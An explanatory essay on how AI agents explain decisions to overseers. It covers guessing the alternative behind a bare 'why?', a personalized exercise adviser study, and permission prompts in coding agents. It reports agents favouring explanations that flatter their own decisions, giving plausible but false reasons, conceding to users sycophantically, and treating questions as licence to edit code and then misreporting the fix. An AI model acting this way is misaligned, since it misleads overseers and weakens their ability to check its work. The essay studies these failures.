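Expert users under time pressure may do better with a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians made significantly more correct decisions with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant gain, but it also didn't differ significantly from the summary with a recommendation. The clinicians weren't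 picking hypotheses to test, and Miller did not intend evaluative AI for emergencies, so the result is more a sign of the approach's limits than evidence against it.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a looser arrangement, in which the AI still starts from the reasoning that users give for their own investment decisions and builds on it. They found that this fitted into people's decision-making better than an AI that made recommendations.

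### When the best option is not on the list

In the tests of hypothesis-driven tools, participants chose among two or three answers that the researchers gave them. Nobody had to think of a hypothesis, so the experiments can't show whether picking the options protects an overseer who doesn't know about the best one, such as live copying in the server example.

A missing option can also distort the evidence for the options she does ask about. Suppose the house-price tool had left out a fourth category, luxury, which is as common as each of the others and in which 80% of houses are new. Including it would raise the share of new houses outside the "high" category from 20% to 40% and lower the weight of newness in favor of "high" from 1.10 to 0.41. Without it, the tool overstates the case for "high", and nothing on the screen indicates that a category is missing.

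The tasks also had right answers, whereas an agent's options usually have benefits and drawbacks that people weigh differently. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help to work out what the people affected by a decision care about. An overseer choosing between a short outage tonight and a small risk of losing customer records would need to work that out herself, even with perfect evidence about both options.

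## Guessing the foil when the question is only "why?"

The planners and decision aids described so far rely on the overseer to point to an option, but in ordinary conversation she often doesn't. She sees that the database is offline and asks, "Why did you take it offline?" She may well have an alternative in mind, but the agent has to work out which one. If it guesses wrong, it answers a different question from the one she meant, as Willie Sutton did.

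### How people guess

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested three ideas about how people interpret bare why-questions. The listener might pick the alternative that seemed most likely beforehand, since people tend to ask why when something surprises them. The listener might instead pick the alternative most similar to what happened, or consider what could have happened instead now that the outcome is known, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation.

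They showed 200 people in the United States 15 short vignettes, made up of five situations in three versions each. Every vignette came with three possible foils. Each participant belonged to one of four groups of about 50, and each group answered a different question:

- **Prior expectation:** What could happen next?
- **Closeness:** Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- **Hindsight expectation:** What could have happened instead?
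- **Choice of foil:** Someone asks why it happened. Which alternative did they have in mind?

Besch and Gerstenberg then checked how well the first three groups' answers predicted the fourth group's, across all 45 options.

| Judgment | Correlation with choice of foil | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | .58 | 33% |
| Closeness | .62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | .82 | 67% |

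All three judgments together explained 72% of the variation, so prior expectation and closeness added little to hindsight. A second analysis used each person's choice instead of percentages. Hindsight expectation again predicted choices best, and prior expectation predicted them worse than treating the three foils as equally likely.

One of the vignettes shows how prior and hindsight expectations can differ. Sally and Frank are in a room, and only Frank wants cooler air. Air conditioning would work better than opening the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The possible foils are that Frank opens it, that Sally doesn't open it, and that Sally turns on the air conditioning.

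Before Sally acts, she might well leave the window shut, since she isn't hot and opening it wouldn't help. She might turn on the air conditioning, or Frank might do something himself. Once she has opened the window, we can infer that she wanted to cool the room, perhaps as a favor to Frank. Her choice of a method that doesn't work is now puzzling, so the questioner probably means "rather than turning on the air conditioning". "Because Frank was hot" would be a poor answer, because his discomfort was an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning. In Lipton's terms, it doesn't mark a difference between the fact and the foil.

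This is how Besch and Gerstenberg interpret the vignette. Their participants only picked options, so why they chose them is conjecture. The hindsight question is also close in meaning to the question about the foil, which makes the high correlation less surprising.

A bigger difficulty for AI agents is that Besch and Gerstenberg told the participants who chose foils to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. An overseer usually knows less than her agent. If the server agent considers what could have happened instead, it may think of copying the database live, but the overseer can't have meant that because she doesn't know it is possible. To guess her foil correctly, the agent has to reason from her knowledge rather than its own. In this case, though, the wrong guess would help her more, because the answer would tell her about live copying.

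### How language models guess

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same 15 vignettes to four language models and sampled 50 answers per question from each model. The table shows the number of vignettes in which the model's most common choice of foil matched people's. Random guessing would produce about five matches.

| Model | Matches out of 15 | Variation explained by the model's own hindsight judgments |
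|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% |

The two larger models usually agreed with the majority of people, but they were poor at predicting how divided people were. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower when a model's spread of answers is closer to people's. Using half of the participants to predict the other half gave a score of 0.86. All four models scored between 1.65 and 2.63, which is worse than the 1.10 (ln 3) they would have scored by giving each of the three foils an equal chance. This is probably because they gave the same answer nearly every time, even for questions that people read in different ways. An agent with this habit would seldom recognize that it should check what the overseer meant.

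The last column of the table suggests that the models also didn't choose foils quite the way people do. Hindsight judgments explained 67% of the variation in people's foil choices, about twice as much as in the larger models.

These results probably understate what current agents can do. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first, and Besch and Gerstenberg tested no model newer than GPT-5.2. A working agent can also use the rest of the conversation. If the overseer spent the morning asking about Sunday's maintenance, for example, her questions are a strong clue to her foil. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

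### Foils that are easy to answer

Besch and Gerstenberg also suggest, as an untested idea for future work, that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation. This habit would be fairly sensible among people trying to help each other, because we tend to ask people questions they can answer. If one reading of a question has a good answer and another doesn't, the first is somewhat more likely to be the right one.

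The habit is more worrying when the overseer is using the explanation to judge the agent giving it. The server agent has an excellent answer to "why didn't you leave the database where it was?", a passable one to "why didn't you wait until Sunday?" and a weak one to "why didn't you copy it live?" An agent that prefers questions it can answer well will therefore tend to choose the foil that makes its decision look best, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

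A researcher could test for this bias by asking an agent the same bare "why?" in two situations. The questioner's most likely foil would be the same in both, but the agent would have a good answer to it in only one. Switching to another foil when its answer was weak would be evidence of the bias. We already have some reason to distrust the answers themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had to explain why they left something out of a list mostly gave respectable reasons that were not the real ones.

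### Rules for filling in a missing foil

An agent could apply a fixed rule instead of guessing what the overseer has in mind. *A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2021) describes two such rules. In the first, the foil is the negation of the fact, so "why P?" means "why P rather than not P?" In the second, the foil is the normal case, an idea the paper credits to the psychologist Denis Hilton.

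Their example is a household robot that leaves some clothes in the laundry hamper. Its owner asks why it didn't take them all, and it replies that it is washing only the delicates. Negation works well here because the only way to leave no clothes behind is to take them all. But there are three ways not to take a database offline tonight: leave it alone, wait until Sunday or copy it live. The negation covers all three, so the agent still has to choose one as the foil. In the window vignette, people would probably take the negation to mean that Sally leaves the window shut, but Besch and Gerstenberg think the questioner had a different foil in mind.

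The normal case is usually more specific. If the company does its maintenance on Sundays, the foil is waiting until Sunday, which is a fairly demanding comparison for the agent. However, "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these differ when the usual practice is bad. The rule is also unlikely to yield an option that nobody at the company has tried.

A third approach is to look up which options conflict with the fact. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) develops this approach for formal argumentation, in which a program has a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack each other. The program can accept a group of arguments together if none of them attacks another and the group attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members.

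Borg and Bex illustrate this with a modified version of a system that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops. In their example, the program concludes that a shop is fraudulent if a complaint has led to an investigation and the shop's web address is suspicious. Two arguments attack this conclusion:

1. The complainant has withdrawn the complaint, so there should be no investigation. The counterargument is that the police already know the shop's owner, in which case the withdrawal doesn't count.
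2. The address is on the chamber of commerce's register, so it isn't grounds for suspicion. The counterargument is a recent cancellation of the registration.

Suppose the program has accepted both counterarguments, and an officer asks only why the shop is fraudulent. Because the program has a record of the conflicts, it can find the foils itself. For each foil, Borg and Bex's method gives the reasons that both support the fact and defeat the foil. If the foil is that the complaint no longer stands, the answer is that the withdrawal doesn't count. If the foil is that the address is in order, the answer is that the registration is no longer valid. The officer gets a short answer to each objection without having to think of the objections herself.

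This approach does not require guessing what the officer is thinking, and it can produce several foils instead of one, but somebody has to record the conflicts. The foils in this example are objections to a conclusion rather than alternative actions, though a similar method could work for actions that rule each other out, such as moving the database offline tonight and copying it live tonight.

| Way of choosing the foil | Foil in the server example | How the decision looks |
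|---|---|---|
| What the overseer thinks could have happened instead | Leaving it alone or waiting until Sunday | Excellent or marginal |
| The foil that is easiest to answer | Leaving it alone | Excellent |
| Negation of the fact | Any of the three alternatives | Depends on which one the agent uses |
| Normal case | Waiting until Sunday, if that is the usual practice | Marginal |
| Recorded conflicts | Every recorded option that rules out the offline move | Bad, if live copying is on record |

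Only the last approach has a good chance of bringing up live copying, which may not be what the overseer was asking about. Guessing her foil correctly makes the answer relevant to her question, but also limits the comparison to options she already knows.

### Repairing a wrong guess

The easiest fix is for the agent to state the foil it has assumed. "I moved the database tonight rather than waiting until Sunday, because the disk might have failed first" takes only a few more words than "because the disk might have failed". If the overseer wanted to know why there had to be an outage at all, she can see that the agent has answered a different question. Without the extra words, she might mistake the reason for an answer to her own question. This relies on her reading closely enough to notice the mismatch.

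The agent could also ask which alternative she meant. Asking takes more of her time, so it makes most sense when the likely foils would lead to different verdicts. If the decision is clearly better than both, the agent can cover both in one answer. If it saves $28,000 against one and only $3,000 against the other, the agent should find out which she means. The agent still writes the options in its question, much as a language model wrote the suggested questions in Fouilhé and colleagues' planning system. A list that left out live copying would make her feel consulted without telling her about the best option.

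Sometimes the agent should reject the question because one of van Fraassen's presuppositions is false. For a decision, a natural presupposition to add is that the agent could have chosen the foil. Suppose the overseer wants to know why the agent didn't switch customers to the standby server, but the company doesn't have one. The agent should tell her so. If it only explained why the offline move was better, she would go on believing that there was a standby server.

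An agent could abuse this repair, because "that wasn't possible" ends the discussion and is often hard for an overseer to check. She should ask what made the option impossible. The lack of a tested script is a reason not to copy the database live, but the agent might have been able to write and test one. Even an honest answer can be too broad. In the warehouse example, the planner found no solution when Tom had to load the pallet at one particular time, although he could have loaded it later.

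### When a question sounds like an order

All of this assumes that the agent treats "why?" as a request for an explanation. Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, found that questions like "why did you do that?" ask for information the speaker may lack, but also convey that what happened doesn't make sense and so may not have been justified. People therefore often use them to complain, criticize or blame. An agent that detects disapproval in a "why?" will sometimes be right, but it may then try to fix the supposed problem instead of explaining what it did.

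Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. A developer working on a presentation asked a coding agent, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent changed the document's aspect ratio to 4:3, wrongly called this portrait, and said it had fixed the problem. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape.

The agent seems to have stressed "landscape", which makes portrait the foil. With the stress on "slide 2", the question would have been why that slide looked different from the others. The published excerpt doesn't show which the developer meant, but the question clearly wasn't a request for portrait slides. If the agent had only answered the question, a wrong guess about the foil would only have confused the developer briefly. Because it acted on the guess, the developer had an unwanted change to undo and still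 had no explanation of slide 2.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. The model found 16,118 such episodes. In 10.2% of them, the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative, and this share fell between February 2025 and April 2026. One of the two recurring patterns in this group was treating a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. Tang and colleagues don't report how common this pattern was by itself, and they couldn't count cases in which the developer silently undid the change, so we can't tell from these figures how often a "why?" leads to an unwanted edit.

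An agent may also change its mind when the overseer names an alternative. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models a question and then pushed a particular answer three times, with wording like "Are you sure it isn't X?" For questions with a right answer, X was always wrong. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing X, excluding those where it endorsed X from the start.

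| Type of question | Endorsed X |
|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles in which one clue rules out X | 6.4% |
| Puzzles in which ruling out X takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The models mostly conceded when they could not check the claim. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 35.5% of conversations about problems they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about problems they could. These results are for models with reasoning switched off. When Yang and colleagues reran two models with maximum reasoning, neither conceded on any puzzle. Reasoning made less difference in conversations about personal choices. One of the two models still endorsed the user's choice in 25.2% of them, down from 44.2%, and the other stayed at about 90%.

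An agent's decisions usually fall somewhere between a puzzle and a personal choice. The server agent can estimate how likely the disk is to fail before Sunday. But weighing an outage tonight against a small risk of losing customer records is partly a matter of preference, and there the agent might yield to almost any suggestion.

Yang and colleagues' wording is more forceful than "why didn't you do X?", so a neutral question might have less effect. But in some models, simply mentioning X is enough. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the alternative answer from the criticism that usually comes with it. In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then compared several follow-up messages:

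- When the message asked the model to answer again, it abandoned 5 of its 119 right answers.
- When the message called the answer wrong but offered no alternative, it abandoned 71.
- When the message stated a wrong alternative without any criticism, it abandoned 77.

When the message instead stated the right answer without criticism, the model corrected 57 of its 81 mistakes (70%). It gave up 65% of its right answers when the user's suggestion was wrong, so a changed answer was almost no evidence that the user had a better one. Yang and colleagues' results show that newer models are much steadier on simple facts, but the same problem could arise wherever a model can't check the suggestion.

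Neither experiment tested a request for an explanation, so it is uncertain how often agents back down when asked "why didn't you do X?" Naming the foil shows the agent which comparison the overseer wants, but if agents do back down, it may also lead the agent to abandon a sound decision. "You're right, I should have waited until Sunday" is not an explanation, and she could easily take it as confirmation that waiting was better.

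Yang and colleagues advise users to ask neutrally, or to have the model compare several candidates without indicating a favorite. Our overseer might write, "Don't change anything yet. Compare moving the database tonight with waiting until Sunday and with any other option you had." This makes clear that she wants an explanation, not a new plan, and names her foil without suggesting she prefers it. It also lets the agent mention live copying, although the agent still decides whether to do so.

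## An exercise adviser that predicts the user's own choice

An agent can also predict what the overseer would have chosen herself and use that as the foil, before she asks anything. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built an adviser that explains its recommendations by contrasting them with the user's predicted choice. They compared it with versions that got the foil from the user, picked it at random or used none. The adviser recommends exercise for fictional people, a task that needs no training but involves trade-offs like those in choosing a medical treatment.

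The main aim was to teach users. People who receive AI recommendations often don't get better at the task, even when the explanations contain facts they could learn from. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that this was partly because most explanations give reasons for the recommendation and ignore what the user had in mind. Teaching also matters for oversight, because an overseer with better judgment is more likely to notice a bad decision.

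### How the adviser builds an explanation

The adviser has four parts:

1. A task model scores each exercise for the person in question and recommends the one with the highest score. This is the fact.
2. A model of lay people's choices picks the exercise they would be most likely to choose instead. This is the foil.
3. A contrast step subtracts the foil's weighted features from the fact's to find where the two differ.
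4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text.

The first two parts use the same formula to score an exercise *y* for a person *x*:

score = *w* · *g*(*x*, *y*)

Here *g* is a list of numbers for how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and *w* is a list of weights for how much each number counts. Buçinca and colleagues derived the task model's weights, *w*ₑ, from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. They derived the other model's weights from 100 choices by 20 lay people. The contrast step then computes

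Δ = *w*ₑ ∘ *g*(*x*, fact) − *w*ₑ ∘ *g*(*x*, foil)

where ∘ means multiplying feature by feature. A positive entry in Δ favors the fact and a negative one favors the foil. The explanation leaves out features with an entry of zero.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who gets little exercise. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys group and indoor activities. The adviser recommends pilates, and the foil is resistance training. The invented numbers in the table show how the two models can disagree, assuming both exercises suit her equally well in every other respect.

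| | Pilates | Resistance training |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with muscle building | 1 | 2 |
| Fit with flexibility | 2 | 0 |
| Expert's score (both goals count equally) | 3 | 2 |
| Lay people's score (muscle building counts triple) | 5 | 6 |

With the expert's weights, Δ is −1 for muscle building and +2 for flexibility. The adviser therefore begins its explanation by granting that resistance training may build more muscle, then argues that pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation adds that pilates is gentle enough for Natalie and that she can do it indoors in a group. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, those extra reasons don't explain the choice if resistance training suits her just as well in those respects.

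The contrast step applies the expert's weights to both exercises, so the lay people's weights only determine the foil. In the invented example, the disagreement is about how much muscle building matters, but the explanation doesn't mention it. The omission does little harm if the expert is right. But suppose an overseer cares more than her agent does about avoiding outages on weekdays. An agent using this method would treat that preference as a mistake to correct.

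### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analyzed results from 628 adults in the United States. Each answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then another 5 alone. For every question, they chose the best of seven exercises for a new fictional person. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes, and made it right on 10 of the 14 questions (71.4%). People without help were right about 30% of the time.

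The predicted-foil group saw the recommendation next to an exercise labeled as many people's choice, with an explanation of why the recommendation was better. The random-foil group saw the same display with a foil drawn at random from the other six exercises. The third group chose an exercise first, then read why the AI's choice was better than their own. If they had chosen what the AI recommended, they got a one-sided explanation. The fourth group always got one-sided explanations, and the fifth had no AI.

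| Help with the 14 questions | Later unaided score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | .47 | .58 |
| User's own choice as foil | .43 | .59 |
| Random foil | .41 | .54 |
| One-sided explanation | .39 | .58 |
| No AI | .32 | – |

The later score is the share of the last five questions that people got right, adjusted for how they did on the first five. Overreliance is how often they gave the AI's answer when that answer was wrong.

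All three groups shown foils later scored significantly higher than the group without AI, but the group given one-sided explanations did not. The predicted-foil group also scored significantly higher than the one-sided group (p = 0.02), though only by about 0.4 of a question out of five. Its lead over the random-foil group was close to significant (p = 0.09). Its lead over the group whose foil was the user's own choice was not significant, nor was that group's lead over the one-sided group.

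The comparisons with the no-AI group may slightly overstate how well the groups with AI did. Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe doing so only for the groups with AI.

The experiment therefore gives some support for predicting a foil over giving none, but it doesn't show that predicting the user's choice works better than asking for it. The people who answered first also saw fewer contrasts, because they got a one-sided explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. Their first answers improved over the 14 questions, while the answers of people without AI showed no significant overall improvement.

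While people had help, the teaching made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those with predicted foils got 56% of the questions right, compared with 57% for those who answered first and 58% for those with one-sided explanations.

### Committing first and being corrected

People who answered first felt significantly less competent than the other groups with AI. They also scored lower on connection to the AI, a measure that included trust. They felt less autonomous than the predicted-foil, random-foil and no-AI groups, and about as autonomous as the one-sided group.

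These feelings were a poor guide to how well the help worked. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and those who felt more connected to the AI were somewhat more likely to follow it when it was wrong (r = 0.22). A company that chose its agent's explanations by asking overseers what they liked could easily choose badly. But overseers' discomfort still matters, because they may stop using a tool that keeps telling them they are wrong.

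Answering first also failed to protect people from bad advice. In earlier experiments with one-sided explanations, people who had already committed to an answer were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In this study, overreliance among people who answered first was .59, about the same as in the one-sided group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were more persuasive because they addressed the user's answer and gave evidence against it. If so, an overseer who names her foil gets a more relevant explanation but also tells the agent which view to argue against.

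### Two bad options

On the four questions where the adviser was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too. Buçinca and colleagues replaced the expert's choice with the wrong answer that lay people were most likely to give, so that the mistake would look reasonable, and used the next most likely wrong answer as the foil. People in this group therefore read a comparison of two wrong answers, and the right one appeared only in the drop-down list.

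Suppose the adviser had recommended resistance training to Natalie, with aerobics as the foil. It could have truthfully explained that resistance training builds more muscle. Someone could confirm that claim and still never think about pilates. Buçinca and colleagues designed the study so that the AI supported even its wrong recommendations with true facts.

On these four questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The overreliance figures partly reflect mistakes people would have made anyway, since the AI's wrong answers were popular ones, but the fall in accuracy shows that the advice did harm. People learned the most from explanations that used the predicted foil, but those explanations did not make them measurably better at resisting the adviser's mistakes than one-sided explanations did.

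In principle, a weak foil could make matters worse. Psychologists have found that adding a clearly inferior option can make a similar but better one more attractive, which they call the decoy effect. In an example from *Maximin Safety* (2015), the share of people who chose a good pen over $6 rose from 36% to 46% when they could also choose a worse pen. An earlier experiment described in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) is closer to the adviser's case. People judging search results tended to rate an irrelevant document as more relevant when another irrelevant document was clearly worse.

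The exercise study found no sign of this effect, because overreliance was not significantly higher with a foil than without one. But its foils were fairly sensible: even a random exercise met some of the person's needs, whereas a true decoy is worse in every way than the option it is meant to promote. An agent seeking approval could choose a much weaker foil.

Among people who rejected the recommendation, those who had been shown a foil were more likely to choose that exercise than those who had seen only a one-sided explanation. They chose random foils about as often as predicted ones. An overseer who overrules her agent might likewise choose whichever alternative it happened to mention. If the server agent mentioned only leaving the database where it was, she might reject the offline move and leave the database there, which is the most expensive option.

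### If the foil had been better than the fact

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people shown predicted foils relied on the AI as much as the others did because they settled for the better of two poor options. The experiment can't show whether a good foil would have helped them, because it wasn't designed to show any group a foil that was better than the fact.

Some explanations may have accidentally argued against the right answer, because GPT-4 was always instructed to explain why the fact was better than the foil. When the AI was wrong, a foil drawn at random from the other six exercises would be the right one about one time in six. Some of the people who answered first were presumably right before the AI contradicted them, and they would have read an argument against their correct answer. Buçinca and colleagues do not report such cases separately.

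A real adviser doesn't know when it is wrong, so it would use the user's most likely alternative as the foil whether or not that alternative was wrong. In a test with 50 new fictional people, the model of lay people's choices matched the expert's model 60% of the time. When a real adviser was wrong, its foil might therefore sometimes be the right answer. The experiment excluded this possibility from the predicted-foil group, so it may underestimate how much a predicted foil can help.

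But two later studies suggest that people often miss a right answer even when an AI shows it to them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Some saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, with no sign of which one the AI ranked highest.

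When the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, few of the people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one. Only 11% did on a task about detecting dishonest AI behavior, and 16% did on a task about which of two replies someone had preferred. Picking a candidate at random would have worked better.

On questions that the AI got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time when they had no help and 20.6% of the time when they saw the list of candidates. This suggests that the list led to some of the mistakes, but the records don't establish that people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

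Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with an explanation for each, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly alone, and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues also examined 44 questions where one of the two suggestions was right, and the majority of people adopted it on 24 of them. On two of the harder sets of questions, the right answer that people missed was often the second suggestion, so they may have settled on the first.

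In both studies, the AI gave a reason in favor of every candidate, whereas the exercise adviser argued against its foil. That would presumably make the foil even easier to dismiss when it was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI answers after reading evidence for the alternatives than after reading only support for the AI's answer. So an overseer may need to hear the case for a serious alternative, as she would from Miller's evaluative AI, and not just its name.

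Buçinca and colleagues propose limiting the damage by showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. This should help when the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, but confidence doesn't always do so. On three tasks about spotting deceptive behavior, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. An agent with the same weakness could be most persuasive when it is wrong.

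### Would personalized foils be better?

The adviser used one model of lay people for every user. Buçinca and colleagues argue that modeling each user's own thinking would produce more accurate foils and so help people learn more. Their evidence is that the predicted foil seemed to teach more than the random one, and that the 20 people whose choices trained the model often disagreed. For a doctor, they suggest a model trained on her past decisions.

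The experiment gives this idea only weak support. The user's own answer is the most personal foil possible, but participants who got it did not learn significantly more than those given a one-sided explanation, and their average was lower than the predicted-foil group's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants in the own-answer group had to answer first and saw fewer contrasts. A fair test would show each user a prediction of their own answer before they gave it.

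Such a forecast might also be hard to keep accurate in a working agent. The adviser's model learned from choices that lay people made without AI. An overseer who works with an agent every day makes few choices without its help, and the agent's earlier advice will have shaped many of those.

The more basic objection is that a forecast of the overseer's view never shows her anything outside it. An accurate forecast would leave out live copying, because she would never have chosen an option she didn't know about. A correct guess at the foil behind a bare "why?" would leave it out for the same reason.

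People in the experiment did better on new questions, so they had learned something general about the task, and an overseer who understands a task better may think of more alternatives. But they chose from a fixed list, as did the people who tested the hypothesis-driven tools, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have noticed a missing option.

A personal forecast could also stop producing foils as the overseer comes to agree with the agent, because there is nothing to contrast if it predicts that she would have made the same decision. The people who answered first had the same problem whenever their answer matched the AI's. An overseer used to approving offline moves would get one-sided explanations of them, although she might be the person who most needed to hear about an alternative. The adviser avoided the problem by using the next most likely choice whenever the forecast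 matched the recommendation.

Making the overseer respond to the foil might keep her from simply accepting the agent's answer. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a tool with a mode that makes users engage with counterarguments or plausible alternatives before moving on. But the AI still writes the alternatives, so this addresses her attention more than her knowledge.

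An agent could instead use its model of the overseer to work out what she doesn't know. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that remembers its earlier interactions with a user and estimates which parts of its knowledge are probably new to her. The proposal covers explanations in general, but it suggests choosing foils that the overseer probably doesn't know about. If the server agent had never discussed live copying with her, that would be a reason to mention it. The agent would also need to judge importance, since most of what she hasn't heard of is not worth her time.

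The forecast can also be about someone other than the overseer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using official guidelines as the foil where they exist, and cite earlier research in which doctors wanted AI systems to compare their suggestions with the existing standard of care. A model trained on the decisions of experienced database administrators might well predict a live copy. The agent would then have to explain why it took the database offline instead, even though the overseer hadn't known to ask.

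## Permission prompts in coding agents and the no-action foil

Unlike the exercise adviser, which always named an alternative to its recommendation, a coding agent that asks permission to run a command usually names none. The overseer can allow the command or refuse it, so the foil is that the command doesn't run. This no-action foil comes from the design of the prompt, so neither the overseer nor the agent chooses it.

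### What the overseer can answer

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits a developer's files and runs commands on her computer. In its Manual mode, it stops before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for a command that runs a project's tests. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" There are four possible answers:

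- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again about commands that begin the same way.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the overseer.
- No.

The three kinds of "yes" differ only in who checks later commands. For the current command, the contrast class contains only this action and no action. The overseer can add a comment to her answer, such as "copy the database live instead", but she has to think of the alternative herself.

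Reviewing a plan is different because the overseer normally gets another plan if she turns one down, so she is comparing it with a better plan rather than with nothing. In Anthropic's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan before it edits anything. The overseer can approve the plan and leave the steps to auto mode, approve it and check each edit herself, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

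The agent can also ask multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the agent, it can ask up to four at a time, each with two to four options that it writes. The guide also explains how to add an "Other" choice where users can type their own answer. Our server agent might ask how to move the database and offer three options: offline tonight, offline on Sunday, or live tonight. An overseer who had never heard of live copying would learn about it from the third option. If the agent left that option out, she couldn't enter it under "Other" because she wouldn't know it existed.

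Other companies are also starting to offer overseers more than a yes-or-no choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back to the overseer so that she can change the details of an action before it runs.

### Why people approve so many commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The difference in foils is one possible explanation among several. People may accept commands because the only alternative is to get nothing done, and reject plans because they can ask for a better one.

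The simplest explanation is that most commands are harmless. Anthropic thinks this is likely, and if it is true, a careful overseer should approve nearly all of them. An experiment with a higher share of bad actions gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. They blocked the rest, even though the choice was still to allow or block each action.

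Suppose a developer refuses 60% of overreaching commands, as these people did, and approves everything else. She would approve 97% of prompts if one command in 20 overreached. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether she is paying attention.

The 97% also leaves out commands that no longer trigger a prompt, which may include many of the most routine ones. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. The commands that still trigger a prompt are therefore probably less routine than the agent's commands in general.

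People also tire of prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 respondents, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. In a controlled study with paid testers, Anthropic found that people missed most of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts, and missed more as sessions went on, while its automated reviewer caught most of them. Anthropic published this result to justify making automated review the default, but it fits the practitioners' own reports. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

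Finally, plans and commands are different things to judge. A plan has many parts, and an overseer may send it back because she dislikes one of them. If she had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, she would reject a 16-step plan with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

This is only an illustration, but it shows that the gap between the two figures could arise without any effect of the foil. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started the task, and people who ask for a plan may be more inclined to criticize it.

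Plans also let overseers see the problems they most often object to. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Fewer mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An overseer can judge the agent's direction from a plan, but seldom from a single command.

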